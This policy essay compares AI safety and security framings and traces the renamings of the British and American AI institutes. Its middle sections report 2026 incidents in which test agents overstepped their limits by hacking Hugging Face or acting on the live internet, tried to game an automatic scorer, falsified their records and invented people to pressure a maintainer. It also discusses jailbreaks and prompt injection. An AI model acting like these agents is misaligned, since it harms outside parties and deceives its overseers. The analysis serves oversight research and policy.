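Whatever a company or a government calls its teams, it has to decide who deals with a particular problem. The two main ways of dividing the fields each supply a question for this. Lin and colleagues would ask whether somebody intended the harm. Qi and colleagues would ask whether the thing to protect is the AI system or the world around it. Intended harm points to security, and so does a threat to the system. Here are six cases with both answers:

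| Case | Did someone intend the harm? | What needs protecting? | Do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic tool misses more tumours in one group of patients because of its training data | No: safety | The world: safety | Yes |
| Someone alters a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it | Yes: security | The system, then the world: both | Partly |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes: security | The system: security | Yes |
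| A hidden instruction makes an email assistant leak its user's messages | Yes: security | Depends on whether the mailbox is part of the system | Depends |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets advice on making a weapon | Depends on the user | The guardrail and the possible victims: both | Often not |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's systems, though nobody asked it to | No person did: safety | The other company: safety for the agent's developer, security for the victim | Not for the victim |

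The first and third rows are easy to classify because nobody has tampered with the diagnostic tool, and the thief takes part of the system on purpose.

The road sign case is harder to assign to one field. If somebody sticks tape on a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit, the car's perception fails first, and then the car hits a pedestrian. Qi and colleagues describe such cases as a chain that begins with a security failure and ends in a safety harm. This description is sensible, but it names two fields, so it doesn't settle who should fix the car. That may not matter much here, because a car that checked signs against a map would be harder to fool with tape and would also cope better with a sign half covered in snow.

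For the email assistant, the answer depends on where the system ends. If the system is only the language model, the emails lie outside it and the model has harmed its user, which is a safety problem. If the system includes the mailbox, an attacker has breached its confidentiality, which is a security problem. Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as a security breach, but add that a model may be easier to manipulate because poor alignment has left it too trusting. They also warn of a cycle in which fixing one weakness creates another. For example, training the assistant to disregard instructions in documents might make it ignore a to-do list its user wrote.

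### Jailbreaks

If intent decides the field, a jailbreak's classification depends on the user, since a terrorist means harm and a bored student doesn't. Lin and colleagues' own summary of chatbot risks lists keeping a model from giving inherently harmful instructions under safety, and defending it against jailbreaks under security. So the same harmful instructions expose a safety problem if a user gets them by asking plainly, and a security problem if the user gets them with a trick.

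Researchers have also disagreed about whether jailbreaks are worth worrying about. Qi and colleagues report that critics often cite the example of asking a model how to build a bomb. The jailbroken model answers, but the answer is naive and impractical, so the critics see no real danger in it.

The security side replies that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure even if the resulting answer is poor. Qi and colleagues describe attacks on guardrails and defences against them as a self-contained contest that researchers can study even while the harm from current models is moderate. They think this work prepares developers for more powerful models, whose answers are likely to be more dangerous.

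The critics measure how much a model's answer helps someone who wants to do harm, compared with what that person could do without the model, while the security researchers measure how often an attack gets past the guardrail.

Suppose testers try 100 jailbreaks on a chatbot. Ninety get an answer to a forbidden question, but experts find only one answer that would help a person who already has a search engine. A year later the developer has a better guardrail and a more knowledgeable model. Now only 20 jailbreaks work, but 15 of the answers would help. The guardrail is much better, but the chatbot is more dangerous. Somebody who saw only one of these counts would wrongly assume that the other had moved in the same direction.

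Each side tends to draw a conclusion its measurement can't support. The critics may be right about the model they tested, but they would have to repeat the test for every new model. They also consider only the advice a model gives. An assistant that can make payments needs no expert knowledge to empty an account, so jailbreaking it could do serious damage even if its advice is poor. On the other side, the rate at which a guardrail breaks doesn't show how much to spend on fixing it, because a guardrail against swearing might break as often as one against weapons advice. The rate also leaves out fraudsters who get fake bank letters simply by asking, when no guardrail covers that request.

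In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, against the best-defended systems. For those systems, this settles the security question of whether the guardrails can still be broken. How much harm the jailbreaks could do depends on what information the models can provide and what they have permission to do, which requires separate testing.

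### Two incidents in July 2026

In the last row of the table, the AI system has gone wrong and is also the attacker. This was largely a theoretical problem until OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American national security think tank CNAS, described the intrusion as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping a test environment and hacking another company.

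OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work in isolation from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

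The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

The agents did all this to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI at first thought that the agents were trying to steal the solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had an answer but thought the scorer might reject it because of how they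 had got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The second incident happened at AISI later the same month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), investigators reviewed 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models and found ten in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

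In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape.

Agents acted outside their limits in ten of 122 runs, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. AISI warns against generalising from so few events under such permissive conditions. Some of the runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes acted outside their limits when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

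### What people called the incidents

OpenAI's vocabulary changed within five weeks. Its first announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), appeared under the heading "Security" and described an "unprecedented cyber incident". But in the same announcement Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that no company working in secret would solve "AI safety". By 26 August OpenAI was calling the agents' behaviour "misaligned" and the incident a "warning shot", evidence that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

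AISI made much the same change. In July it declared a "security incident". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI published a follow-up on "alignment failures" in October. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". METR used both vocabularies at once, referring to a "hacking incident" and to "misalignment incidents".

There was probably a reason for this order. On the first day, responders needed to know what the intruder had reached and how to shut it out, and they could do that without knowing what it was trying to achieve. Investigators could comment on misalignment only after reading the agents' reasoning.

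Journalists mostly chose words that suggest a crime or a revolt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used the word "breach". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) used both "cyberattack" and "rogue AI incident". The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) used the institute's old name eighteen months after Kyle had changed it.

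Security specialists' descriptions were more inventive. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, used his own term, "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Willison (2026) used "accidental attack" in the title *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The phrase is almost a contradiction under Lin and colleagues' definitions, but it describes the event quite well, because the agents broke in on purpose and OpenAI let them do it by accident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasized the people who missed the warning signs.

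American officials treated the intrusion partly as a matter of product safety. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). In Britain, AISI wrote that harm could come from agents taking unintended actions as well as from people misusing models. Kyle had given a similar warning in 2025 about risks from the models themselves.

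### Whether an AI system can be an adversary

Hardly anybody has said outright that these incidents show the distinction between safety and security has collapsed, though that is one possible conclusion. Hong and colleagues come closest, by refusing to sort the rules for AI agents into two groups. CyberScoop also summarised OpenAI's findings as "a failure of alignment as much as it was a failure of security".

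The two fields remain distinct even though some cases belong to both, because other rows in the table belong to only one. The biased diagnostic tool is a safety problem with no attacker, so tightening the hospital's security would not stop it from missing tumours. Stealing a model's weights is a security problem even if the model behaves perfectly. Cases like the last row may well become more common as companies use more agents, which would make the distinction less useful but not meaningless.

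One could also conclude that the distinction still holds if "adversary" includes AI systems. The security chapter of OpenAI's technical report supports this view. It compares the agents' conduct with coordinated attacks by "traditional threat actors" and advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. *AI Security Priorities* had already counted containing possibly malicious agents as security work, and Hendrycks and colleagues had accepted in 2021 that an adversary might be a system.

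Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, people working for states, and malicious insiders. But their description of what an adversary wants is broader. It includes seeking to "achieve unauthorized objectives", which the agents at Hugging Face were certainly doing.

A security breach has never really required malice. It is enough that somebody deliberately gets past a barrier. A guard who catches a student breaking into an office to read next week's exam treats him as an intruder, even though the student doesn't want to hurt the school. The agents also deliberately got past a barrier, although Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that they had no malicious intent and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

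Some agents also recognised the barrier. One reasoned that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. Many agents also tried to make their records look as if they had obtained their answers properly. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read, and that there was little sign of agents trying to deceive human reviewers.

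The incidents differ in what the agents believed about their situation, which matters. Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its Claude models reached the live internet during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. An agent in that position could do real harm while believing that it was in a simulation. AISI says the evidence on what its agents believed is mixed. The same outward behaviour could therefore count as an attack in one test and as something closer to an accident in another, and an investigator may have only the agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it believed.

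The wider definition of an adversary fits the table fairly well. It changes only the last row, where the agent becomes an attacker. It must have looked like one to Hugging Face, whose staff had to contain the intrusion before anyone knew who was behind it. The diagnostic tool remains a safety case because it doesn't search for weaknesses.

The definition leaves out the remedy. A developer can retrain a model that attacks, which a bank can't do with its robbers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. METR puts the word in quotation marks, and the question is useful whether or not an agent really has motives. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which no firewall would correct, and that cheating had become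 more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model.

This makes the remaining view attractive. It treats safety and security as two sets of skills and holds that a single risk may need both. Qi and colleagues are the closest source for this view. They write that the fields often need different expertise, but they also keep the fields' objectives separate.

OpenAI's technical report is arranged in roughly this way, with separate chapters on the security and alignment lessons from the same few days. The security chapter recommends several independent controls, so that an intruder who defeats one still faces the others. The alignment chapter attributes the agents' going beyond their task to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Security staff are now isolating the test machines more strictly, while alignment researchers are training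 models to stop or ask for help when they can't complete a task properly. AISI likewise said it was analysing its incident from both perspectives.

This view gives an answer for every row of the table because nobody has to choose a single field. People who study bias can work on the diagnostic tool, and security engineers can guard the weights. For the jailbreak, one group can test the guardrail while the other judges the answers. But even the skills overlap. OpenAI monitors its models by having software read their written reasoning for signs of misconduct, a method from alignment research that it now lists under security. It hadn't applied this monitoring to the tests in question, but says that doing so would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

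Dividing work by skill also doesn't settle who is in charge, and unclear authority was a large part of the problem at OpenAI. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alarm from a security tool to the test but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, responders closed the holes they had found and testing resumed, but the leaders responsible did not know how important the messages between agents were. By 8 July, the agents were communicating again.

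OpenAI doesn't attribute these mistakes to a split between safety and security, but its new procedure looks designed for warnings that could concern either field. The most dangerous behaviour now triggers an alert to both researchers and security engineers. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

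## Whether new names changed what the British and American institutes do

OpenAI changed how its researchers and security engineers respond to an alarm without renaming either group. Britain and the United States, by contrast, have renamed the AI institutes they founded in 2023, Britain once and the United States twice. These three renamings are a chance to see whether a new name changes the work.

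Comparing an institute's mandate, teams, budget, leaders and publications before and after its renaming can easily overstate the name's effect, because both governments changed other things along with the names. In both countries, a different party had also come to power since the institute's founding, so an election could explain both the new name and the new work.

### The British institute's mandate and research

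The name "AI Safety Institute" was itself new in November 2023, when the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the existing Frontier AI Taskforce would become the institute. Ian Hogarth remained chair, and the taskforce's advisory board, whose members came from fields such as national security and computer science, went on to advise the institute. People with a security background were therefore involved before the body had either of its later names.

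Under the same announcement, the institute was to test new models before and after their release. Its original remit was wide and covered bias as well as loss of control. In 2025 Kyle dropped bias from the remit but kept loss of control.

The institute's founding overview listed four subjects for testing: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Its 2025 research agenda still covers all four, but crime is now a separate subject, and the work on society is mostly about how AI influences people, for example by persuading them or making them emotionally dependent on it. The agenda has no obvious place for a study of whether a hiring system discriminates against women.

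The institute has also funded what most people would call safety research. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that began with about £15 million. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, first published that December, covers loss of control and effects on society as well as weapons and hacking.

The Center for AI Policy had feared that a focus on misuse would crowd out attention to accidents. The Alignment Project is a good answer to that fear about misalignment, but less so about ordinary faults, such as an error in the software that runs an electricity grid.

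The criminal misuse team is the clearest addition to the British institute's work. The UK government announced it in the same press release as the new name, so the two may be linked, but the institute could have set up the same team under its old name. Ministers could also have dropped bias from its remit without renaming it.

But the name may make both decisions harder to reverse, although nobody seems to have tried yet. A later minister who wanted research on biased hiring, for example, would have to explain why a security institute was doing it.

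### Who runs the British institute

In autumn 2025 the institute hired Adam Beaumont, whose background matched its new name, as interim director. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts communications. *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, said that his appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies.

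The post was vacant because Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had been promoted to a senior post in the department that housed the institute. The new name might have influenced the choice of Beaumont as his successor, but a government that wanted help with AI-enabled hacking could also have chosen him to lead an AI Safety Institute. Beaumont referred to both safety and security, saying that he wanted to help Britain and its partners deal with AI's challenges "safely and securely".

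Other people's roles changed at about the same time. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) announced in August that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would split her time between the institute and Downing Street. A reshuffle then replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall and made Kanishka Narayan the minister responsible for the institute. By November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors. With this much turnover, it would be hard to attribute a particular decision to the new name, or even to Beaumont.

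### A security institute's warning about control

On 30 November 2026 the institute published a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about a danger that doesn't require an attacker. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they said they were highly uncertain about this. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

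They were worried because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs a better successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. People might soon be unable to check the results. The directors wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", so the timing of the letter had much more to do with AI's capabilities than with the institute's name.

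The letter is good evidence that the word "security" did not stop the institute from working on loss of control. It's weaker evidence that names make no difference, because Kyle had left loss of control in the remit. A study of bias from the renamed institute would have been stronger evidence for that claim.

Burnham relied on the Security Institute's advice and then called the subject "AI safety". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants the G20 countries to agree to it in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. He offered other countries the institute's expertise to help make the most advanced models safe, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

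The proposed agreement has four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the last part clearly mentions people who mean harm, so most of the compact would belong to safety by Lin and colleagues' test of intent. Yet Burnham was dealing with an attack at the time. It had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said AI tools appeared to have helped the attacker. Outside the institute's name, "security" in the Downing Street announcement refers to computers and networks. This is close to the narrow sense that researchers use, and quite far from what Kyle meant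 when he chose the name.

The press hasn't fully adopted the name either. In September 2026, nineteen months after the change, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* still called the body the "AI Safety Institute" and Narayan the "AI safety minister". In the same article, a government spokesperson called Britain a world leader in "AI security".

LBC was reporting a question in Parliament about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Companies cooperate with these tests voluntarily, so a refusal would limit the institute's work far more than a change of name.

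### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the American institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure by the country's "national security standards".

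The complaint about regulation is odd because the institute belonged to NIST, which helps industry write voluntary standards and has no regulatory role. The institute had made no rules for the renaming to remove. Kyle replaced "safety" with "security" in the British institute's name, whereas Lutnick chose "standards" and "innovation" for the American one and mentioned security only among the institute's duties.

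That list has hardly changed since. As set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, under the centre's latest name, its duties are to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of these systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security
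- assess American and adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for weaknesses in adversaries' systems, such as backdoors and covert malicious behaviour
- work on testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office
- represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international standards

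The centre's tests are supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list leaves out bias and loss of control, and it includes covert behaviour only in systems made by adversaries, although the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were American.

CAISI's publications partly follow this list. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* mentions a report comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones, and in 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But DeepSeek's success had alarmed Washington months before the renaming, and Investing News Network names Chinese competition as one cause of the new policy. The institute would very likely have tested DeepSeek even if it had kept "safety" in its name.

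The centre's research blog also has an article about AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Such cheating is closer to misalignment than to any of the centre's listed duties, so the staff evidently have some freedom to study faults in AI systems that foreign adversaries did not introduce.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who has led efforts to establish the centre in law, said at a hearing in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. He was arguing for a permanent body, which gave him a reason to stress continuity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said at the same hearing that the centre should focus on standards.

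Testing nevertheless seems to have become more important. In early June 2026 the White House asked developers for early access to their models so that the government could examine them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. By October the centre had a role in the administration's plans for testing the most advanced models before release. Evaluating advanced models had been part of the original institute's job, so the government was putting more weight on an old function, even though the centre's new name doesn't refer to it. The government probably did this because the models were becoming more powerful.

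### The "Super Intelligence" order

The American institute's next name came from an order about the whole field, which President Trump signed in late September 2026. The order was titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). It told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits.

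The order said that the technology had advanced far beyond what the people who coined "artificial intelligence" had imagined, and that the new term better captured AI's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Trump gave a simpler reason, calling the old word "a fake word" in remarks quoted in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

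By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The "AI" in the abbreviation now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

For now, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" did. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that the order uses the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence and gives officials 60 days to work on a new one. The existing definition doesn't require a system to be anywhere near as intelligent as a person, so the government may now have to call a fairly simple prediction program Super Intelligence. Researchers still use "superintelligence" for the hypothetical AI that many of them fear.

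The order is a useful test because the centre's name changed but its duties did not. NIST's current list of duties matches the one reported in June 2025 in substance, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST hadn't finished changing the name, as the page's address still contains "aisi", from the original institute, and a news item on it still says "CAISI". The new name did not immediately bring new work, though a few weeks is too short a time to rule out slower effects.

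The centre's managers may have changed more than its duties. On 12 October the Singapore broadcaster CNA carried a Reuters report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the plan, first reported by *The Information*, was a response to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, when it was still CAISI, so the new name can't have started the process.

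### A consortium that dropped "safety" and kept bias

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that advises it on how to measure AI. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium, with about 200 members, and grew to about 280. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The change followed a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that the consortium help promote the development of AI.

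The renamed consortium has six task groups, which cover testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, evaluation science and measurement, documentation, chemical and biological security, and the "bias and limitations" of generative tools, such as chatbots.

Britain's institute stopped working on bias because ministers said it would. The loss of the word "safety" doesn't explain the change, since the consortium lost the word too and kept its research on bias. NIST's announcement did not exclude that research, although the administration behind it was at least as suspicious of such work as the British ministers were.

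This shouldn't count for too much. FedScoop found that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is unclear what the members did under the old name. A task group on bias might produce a good test for discrimination, or it might do very little.

### The name Congress might choose

Neither American renaming was based on legislation, and a future commerce secretary could choose another name. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives backed a bill that would establish the centre in law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Over the bill's history, the names have changed faster than the rest of the text.

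In September 2024 the same committee had approved a bill for a similar centre. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) included evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems in its stated purpose. The corresponding sentence in the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte and four colleagues introduced on 18 June, mentions evaluating AI systems without naming those qualities.

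The House Science Committee's revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), never uses the word "safety". Its main section is still headed "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", as in the 2024 bill. The last line, which adds the centre to a table of contents, calls it the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". That name seems to be an oversight, left in when the centre's name was changed elsewhere in the text.

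"Security" has both of its main meanings in the list of duties. The director would first have to improve protection against seven kinds of threat to AI systems. These include prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering with a model, copying a model and attacks through suppliers, which all concern AI security in the narrow sense. The director would then arrange tests for risks to national and economic security, which is much closer to Kyle's sense. These risks include help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

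The bill still includes some safety research, although the word "safety" has been dropped and the statement of purpose no longer mentions this work. The centre would support standards for the "security and reliability" of AI systems, including their robustness and interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the way a model reaches its answers. A team studying why a medical chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose could fairly claim to be working on both.

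The centre would have no power to regulate, and its agreements with companies would be voluntary. No government in the United States could regulate a company's activity using information the company had given the centre about it. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* presents these limits as preserving NIST's existing role.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It began as part of a much larger draft, which its authors split up because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. The rules for developers of the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) calls these "safety rules". They would make companies report incidents,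 write plans for managing severe risks and submit to independent review. So the FRONTIER Act contains the obligations, and the centre created by the bill with "security" in its name can't make anyone do anything.

By 17 September neither bill had reached the House floor. Obernolte said Congress could combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December. Unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

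They would be doing so in a different Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the same month, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or someone compromises them. Those plans cover both accidents and attacks, so the founders were using "safety" in the broad sense, a year and a half after Lutnick had removed the word from the institute's name.

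If the bill passes, the centre's legal name will contain "AI" again. Trump's order applies only as far as the law permits, and TechRadar notes that it covers official communications and other "non-statutory documents". The centre could therefore still use "SI" throughout its press releases.

### Two very different budgets

Funding has set the two institutes apart far more than their names have. On 30 November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WSOC-TV (2026), that CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That would make the British budget about $80 million.

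The American institute's funding stayed the same when it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that the centre had received $10 million a year in fiscal 2026 and the two previous years.

The word "security" hasn't brought more money in Congress either. Obernolte's large draft of early June 2026 kept the name CAISI and would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, or $300 million in total. The bill that renamed the centre for security, introduced two weeks later, authorises $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in total. There's no sign that the name caused the cut. Obernolte called the lower figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to restore the $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew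 how much the centre would need.

He had a better argument a few weeks later. At a July hearing, he cited OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which he described as a "loss of control", as proof that the centre's work was urgent. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources, since people who can test advanced models earn much more at private companies. The bill would let the centre pay up to 15 experts above the usual government rates. That would help, but 15 people is not many for a body meant to test American and foreign models for risks ranging from hacking to nerve agents.

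Downing Street announced that the latest Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing advanced AI, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It didn't say how much would go to AISI. The prime minister cited the cyberattacks and the pace of AI development to justify the spending, and he could have made the same case for an institute with "safety" in its name.

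### Which changes the names can explain

Setting the renamings side by side helps to separate the names from the instructions that came with them:

| Renaming | New instructions at the time | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Leave out bias, study crime | A team on crime and no programme on bias, with research on control and alignment continuing |
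| US AI Safety Institute to CAISI, June 2025 | Concentrate on national security, foreign systems and American competitiveness | Assessments of Chinese models, while many earlier functions continued |
| NIST's AI Safety Consortium to AI Consortium, May 2026 | Help promote the development of AI | Six new task groups, one of them on bias |
| CAISI to CAISSI, autumn 2026 | None beyond the new vocabulary | The same duties |

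The work changed most where a minister also gave new instructions, and it changed in the direction of those instructions. Duties stayed the same after the one renaming that came without new instructions. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the view that an institute does what its government tells it to do and can pay for, whatever its name.

Elections explain more of the change at the American institute than at the British one. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI months before Lutnick's announcement, and the institute's duty to resist foreign regulation fits his wider policy. In Britain, Labour had governed for seven months before it changed the institute's name, and it kept most of the programme it inherited from the Conservatives.

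New AI capabilities best explain what both governments did in 2026. Britain's institute warned about recursive self-improvement that year, and the White House asked for early access to models. By then the two institutes' names shared only the word "AI", and after September they had no word in common.

Beaumont's appointment is harder to judge. The new name may have made a former intelligence official seem the natural choice. But in October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new group with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, the "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. Governments seem to bring in intelligence officials when they think AI threatens the country, so Britain might have done the same under the old name.

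The decision to drop bias as a research topic can't be separated from the British name change, because Kyle announced both on the same day and for the same reasons. Slower effects are also hard to rule out. An AI Security Institute may attract more applicants from GCHQ and fewer sociologists, and a few years of such hiring would change its research even if no minister ordered it. AISI could check this by comparing the backgrounds of its job applicants before and after February 2025.

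## What mixing the words does to funding, regulation and translation

An institute can often keep doing much the same work under a new name. Wording matters more in grant calls, regulations and international agreements, because people use it to work out what they may or must do. If readers disagree about what "safety" covers, a research team could lose funding, or nobody could be responsible for a particular danger.

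### Two grant programmes

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the university research in the United States, invited proposals for a programme it ran with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. NSF wanted systems that would withstand extreme events, behave safely in unfamiliar settings and stay reliable when people made mistakes. But it stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

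DARPA had funded research on that subject since 2019 through its GARD programme. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explained why with the example of a stop sign altered to make a self-driving car read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind, and DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the researchers produced a platform for testing defences, software tools and a collection of images for studying patches that fool object detectors.

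Suppose a team in 2023 wanted to build a car that reads stop signs correctly even when snow or a vandal's tape covers them. NSF's programme would have paid for the work on snow. To study the tape as well, the team would have had to write a second proposal for different reviewers. The team was probably too late for GARD, because DARPA had invited proposals for it four years earlier.

The team might have had a better chance of funding from another NSF programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. Electronic Design's *$10M grant from NSF establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes one of that programme's awards, for research on weaknesses in machine learning and ways to reduce them. NSF may therefore have excluded attackers from the safety programme simply because another programme already covered them.

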